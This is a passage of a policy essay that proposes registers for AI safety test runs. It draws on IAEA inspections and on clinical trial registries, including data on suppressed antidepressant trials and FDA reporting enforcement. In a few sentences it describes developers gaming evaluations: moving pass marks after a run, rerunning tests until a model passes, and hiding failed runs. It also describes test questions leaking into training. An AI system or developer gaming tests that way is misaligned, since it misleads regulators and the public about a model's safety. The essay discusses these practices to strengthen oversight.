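The agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites until the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some of the countries it was inspecting. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its checks on the correctness and completeness of declarations, which correspond to the accuracy and completeness of a register. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model for an additional agreement with each country, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

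One of the IAEA's methods is to look for traces of nuclear work, declared or undeclared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloth, and laboratories analyse particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The particles can show what material people handle there now or handled in the past. The inspectors first sample their own hands and clothes, in case they have brought particles with them.

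Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit places beyond those they routinely inspect, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. While inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA can visit some places selectively to check for undeclared material, and others only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. It may not use these visits to systematically check everything a country has told it.

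An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. If a developer's invoices showed payments for a computing cluster missing from its list, an inspector could demand that cluster's job log at a day's notice, which would leave less time to delete records. The inspector would not need a general right to search the company, which developers would resist to protect their secrets.

The IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance. It concludes that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use when a broad evaluation finds no indications of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. An inspector of AI tests could likewise report the limits of her findings by stating which records she searched, how many runs she checked and how many omissions her sample could have missed.

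## What clinical trial registries show about compulsory registration

For more than 20 years, governments and medical journals have tried to make public registries of clinical trials complete by requiring researchers to list their trials. As in AI safety, the company that gains from a good result often runs the test. The largest registry, the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, so there is now enough experience to see which rules worked.

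### What happened to the disappointing antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's own reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about them. A trial counted as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had beaten a placebo on the main measure, which the company had to choose in advance. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

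| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's reviews | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials that journals reported as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials that journals presented as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials that never appeared | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |

Journal articles on the older drugs covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, only 51% of trials were positive. The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations of the patients' scores, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. The missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

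In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, the drug had not done significantly better on the main measure. The articles highlighted another measure, and nine left out the result on the main measure. An AI developer could do the same by changing a test's pass mark after running it.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had kept the disappointing trials back or journals had turned them down.

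Disappointing trials of the newer drugs were reported accurately more often. The follow-up puts the rate at 47%, up from 11% (4 of 37) for the older drugs, whose trials it counts slightly differently. But four newer drugs are a small sample, and five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues think that new registration rules probably played a major role in the improvement, though lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants may have had the same effect.

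The list of the 30 newer trials also gives each trial's public registry number, if it has one. All 22 trials with a number appeared in a journal, and none of the six unpublished trials has one. Registration may not be why the 22 were published, since some of the 30 trials may have started before companies routinely registered them. Still, anyone who searched only the public registries would have missed all six unpublished trials.

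### Why the FDA's list made the omissions visible

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It submits the methods before the trial and the results and raw data afterwards, and the FDA's statisticians reanalyse the data. The FDA compiles a table of all the studies from these registrations, and the company can't remove a trial from it because the result was bad.

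The researchers could therefore trace each trial from the table to the journals. They matched trials to articles by drug, dose, number of patients, length and lead investigator. If they found no article, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter. If they had started from the articles instead, which is vouching, they could have confirmed that all 51 published trials took place and still missed the other 23.

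The method works only for drugs that companies tried to sell. A company that abandons a drug after two bad trials never applies for approval, so the FDA never writes the review that outsiders would need. An AI developer that drops a model leaves the same kind of gap.

The FDA had this list for years while doctors relied on the journals. For the eight oldest drugs, Turner's team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. A complete list kept in a regulator's files can improve the regulator's decisions but doesn't inform anyone else.

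### The journals' rule of 2005

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose 12 members then included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, decided to stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials starting from July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient joined. Researchers had until mid-September to register trials already under way.

*Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the journal editors' registration policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect, an increase of 73%. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000, and researchers were adding over 200 a week. Some had feared that registration would be a burden and would stifle competition. The editors, who were reviewing their own policy, called the response overwhelming.

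The rule had force because companies had to register a trial at the start, before they knew the result, if they wanted the option of publishing a good one. If they could have waited for the result, a company with a bad one might have been happy never to publish it, so a ban on publication would have been no threat.

These counts show that the rule changed behaviour, but nobody had a total to compare them with, so the number of trials still missing was unknown. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, also found that companies had left the main outcome measure blank in 24% of 2,670 new entries. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the published article reports a different, more flattering one. According to Turner and colleagues, many journals that claim to support the registration policy still publish trials that were registered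 late or not at all.

The editors at first exempted phase 1 trials, which are early studies of how the body handles a drug and whether it is seriously toxic. They dropped the exemption for trials starting from July 2008, because early trials can give the first sign of danger. They also told researchers to register a trial if they were unsure whether it counted. The same reasoning supports registering exploratory AI tests.

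### The US duty to post results

In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which requires trials to be registered and their results reported. For the trials it covers, the sponsor (the company, university or other body in charge) must post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The law does not cover phase 1 drug trials, observational studies or trials of behavioural therapies. The government took until 2017 to put detailed rules into effect, so the first results under them were due in January 2018.

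*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* describes software that DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote to find every trial due to report results by September 2019.

| | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Due to report | 4,209 | 100% |
| Reported within the year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported at any time | 2,686 | 63.8% |
| Still missing | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The US government's trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, which may explain much of the difference. But once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to post the result at all. This could be because some academics forget the deadline and report late,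 while some companies choose not to report.

The law has probably still helped. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, looked at trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. The share of trials in the registry rose from 64% before the law applied to 100% afterwards, and the share with results there rose from 10% to 100%. Among trials without a positive result, 10 of 29 stayed unpublished before the law applied and none of 6 did afterwards. Turner and colleagues point out that this research is weaker because it covers "pivotal" trials, a label companies often give a trial once they know it went well.

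*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found a similar pattern without that problem. It followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. After five years, 19% had no results anywhere, not even in a conference abstract. Only 46% had results in the registry, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under a legal or funding mandate. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the mandate.

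### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FDA can fine a sponsor for every day that a result is late. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum from $10,000 to $14,724 per study per day by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. The agency first sends a private warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice. If the sponsor doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the formal notice, the FDA can impose the fine.

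It has never done so. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Columbia Gorge News). In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. Its announcement said that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law lacked results. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results.

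An independent tracker puts the figure at 21.5% instead. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trials, attributes the disagreement and much of the inaction to the law's wording. FDA staff must search each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. For the March messages, they used an automatic search and asked recipients to check their own position.

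*The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*, a commentary in Sensible Medicine, describes how reporting rose substantially, even for very old trials, after Europe's drug regulator emailed researchers whose results were missing. The regulator had no power to punish them. The commentary attributes most missing results to sponsors who don't know about the duty to report or don't monitor their own compliance. A reminder can help these sponsors, but a company that is hiding a failure and knows the FDA has never fined anyone has little reason to act on one.

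Nicholas DeVito, who helped build the independent tracker, welcomed the messages but worries that the FDA will not repeat them, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an *Undark* article reprinted by The Good Men Project. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and count how many have since posted their results.

All these reminders work only for trials that have an entry in the registry. A program can search the registry for trials that finished more than a year ago and have no result, but it can't find a trial that nobody registered.

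### Registration at ethics approval

An investigator could find unregistered trials by checking registries for the trials in ethics committees' files, since these committees must approve a trial before it recruits patients. In 2008, Turner and colleagues cited research that had found selective publication in a similar way, by comparing information from ethics committees with published results.

The UK uses ethics applications to register medicine trials. Since January 2022, the Health Research Authority, which runs England's research ethics service, has automatically sent details of newly approved trials from their applications to ISRCTN, a public registry, so researchers don't have to fill in a second form. Sponsors can ask to delay making the details public. Regulations that took effect in April 2026 also require these trials to be registered and a summary of their results to be published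 within a year.

This closes the gap between approval and registration, but the sponsor still has to supply the results. It also doesn't cover every study of surgery or psychotherapy. A company would still find it hard to avoid the whole system, because a hospital is unlikely to let anyone give its patients an experimental drug without approval.

### How AI tests differ from trials

| | Clinical trial | AI test run | What the difference means for a register |
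|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About six per drug in the FDA's antidepressant reviews | 1,000 before one release in the invented example | Software has to create the entries |
| Duration | Months or years | Under two hours for run 0412 | Results are due in hours, not a year |
| Cost of another attempt | Often millions of dollars | Often little more than computing time | A developer can easily repeat a test until the model passes |
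| Permission to start | From an ethics committee, and often a drug regulator | Usually from nobody outside the company | No outside body has a list of planned tests |
| Purpose | Set out in a protocol | Often exploratory | Many runs need only a brief entry |
| Witnesses | Patients, doctors, hospitals | Perhaps one employee | An omission is easier to keep secret |
| Product | The same drug throughout | A new version may exist the next day | Each entry needs the model's fingerprint |

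Most of these differences make omissions easier in AI. A tester can repeat an automated test ten times in an afternoon and report only the best result, while hundreds of people would know if a company did the same with ten antidepressant trials on thousands of patients. The computing cluster's job log partly makes up for the lack of witnesses, because it is a fuller record of what ran than most hospitals could provide.

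### Which lessons carry over

Registering a trial before its result is known is the rule most worth copying. It made the journals' policy effective, and it takes less work in AI, where software can issue a registration number when a test run starts.

The registries also suggest that an outside body should be able to withhold something a company wants until the company registers. Drug companies gave the FDA full lists of their trials because they needed approval, and they registered with ClinicalTrials.gov because they wanted to publish in journals that required it. AI developers don't need to publish in a journal to sell a model, so large customers, cloud companies or a regulator would have to require registration instead.

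The US law shows why it should be easy to tell which tests a rule covers. If staff need to read a file to decide this, they will check few tests. A program should be able to decide it from the register entry, for instance from the model version and the type of test, and the rule should cover the entry even if the developer fills in those fields wrongly. Similarly, DeVito and colleagues note that US law holds sponsors to what their registry entries say, even where the information is out of date.

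A one-year deadline for posting results would be too long for AI. A developer could test a model in October, release it in November and still meet the deadline by posting the failed test result the following September. The result has to be in the register before anyone signs off on the release.

Requiring an outside committee to approve every test wouldn't suit AI either. Ethics committees mainly protect the people in a trial, and most AI tests have no participants. Waiting weeks for permission would also discourage the informal tests that reveal unexpected dangers. The model's server can register each test by issuing the run number when it grants access, much as the UK's ethics application registers clinical trials.

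### Public or confidential registration

Clinical trial registries are public, but there is a serious case against making registers of AI tests public too. Some entries could help people do harm, which news of a failed antidepressant does not. From a public entry for run 0412, a thief could learn that the snapshot of 12 October, without its safeguards, answers dangerous virology questions well. Attackers could learn from a failed safeguard test which kinds of request get past the filters, perhaps before the developer has fixed the problem. If an entry linked to the test questions, later models could learn the answers in training and the test would lose its value. Competitors could also use the register to follow a company's unreleased models from week to week.

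The US law allows some secrecy in medicine too, by letting sponsors delay reporting results for products that the FDA has not yet approved. DeVito and colleagues excluded from their count 666 trials whose sponsors had this permission.

A developer could instead register every run in full with a regulator, on the day of the run, and publish none of the details. This would keep the features that matter most for finding omissions: early entry, a fixed pass mark and a copy the developer can't change. Inspectors could check runs in the job log against the confidential register as easily as against a public one.

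A fully confidential AI register would depend entirely on the regulator, and the FDA's record is not encouraging. Outsiders discovered the missing antidepressant trials in files that the agency had held for years. Outsiders also worked out how many sponsors were breaking the reporting law, at a time when the FDA had fined nobody. They could do so only because the registry was public, and a confidential AI register would spare an inactive regulator that kind of embarrassment.

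It is better to keep the entries confidential and publish the totals. For each model release, the regulator could publish how many runs the developer planned, completed and abandoned, how many the model failed, and how many results were overdue. A journalist could then ask why one company abandoned a fifth of its tests, or why the regulator had done nothing about 40 overdue results. The regulator should combine categories where a total would reveal a particular weakness, such as five failures in virology, and publish the details once the developer has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. Some details, such as working instructions for a weapon, should never become public.
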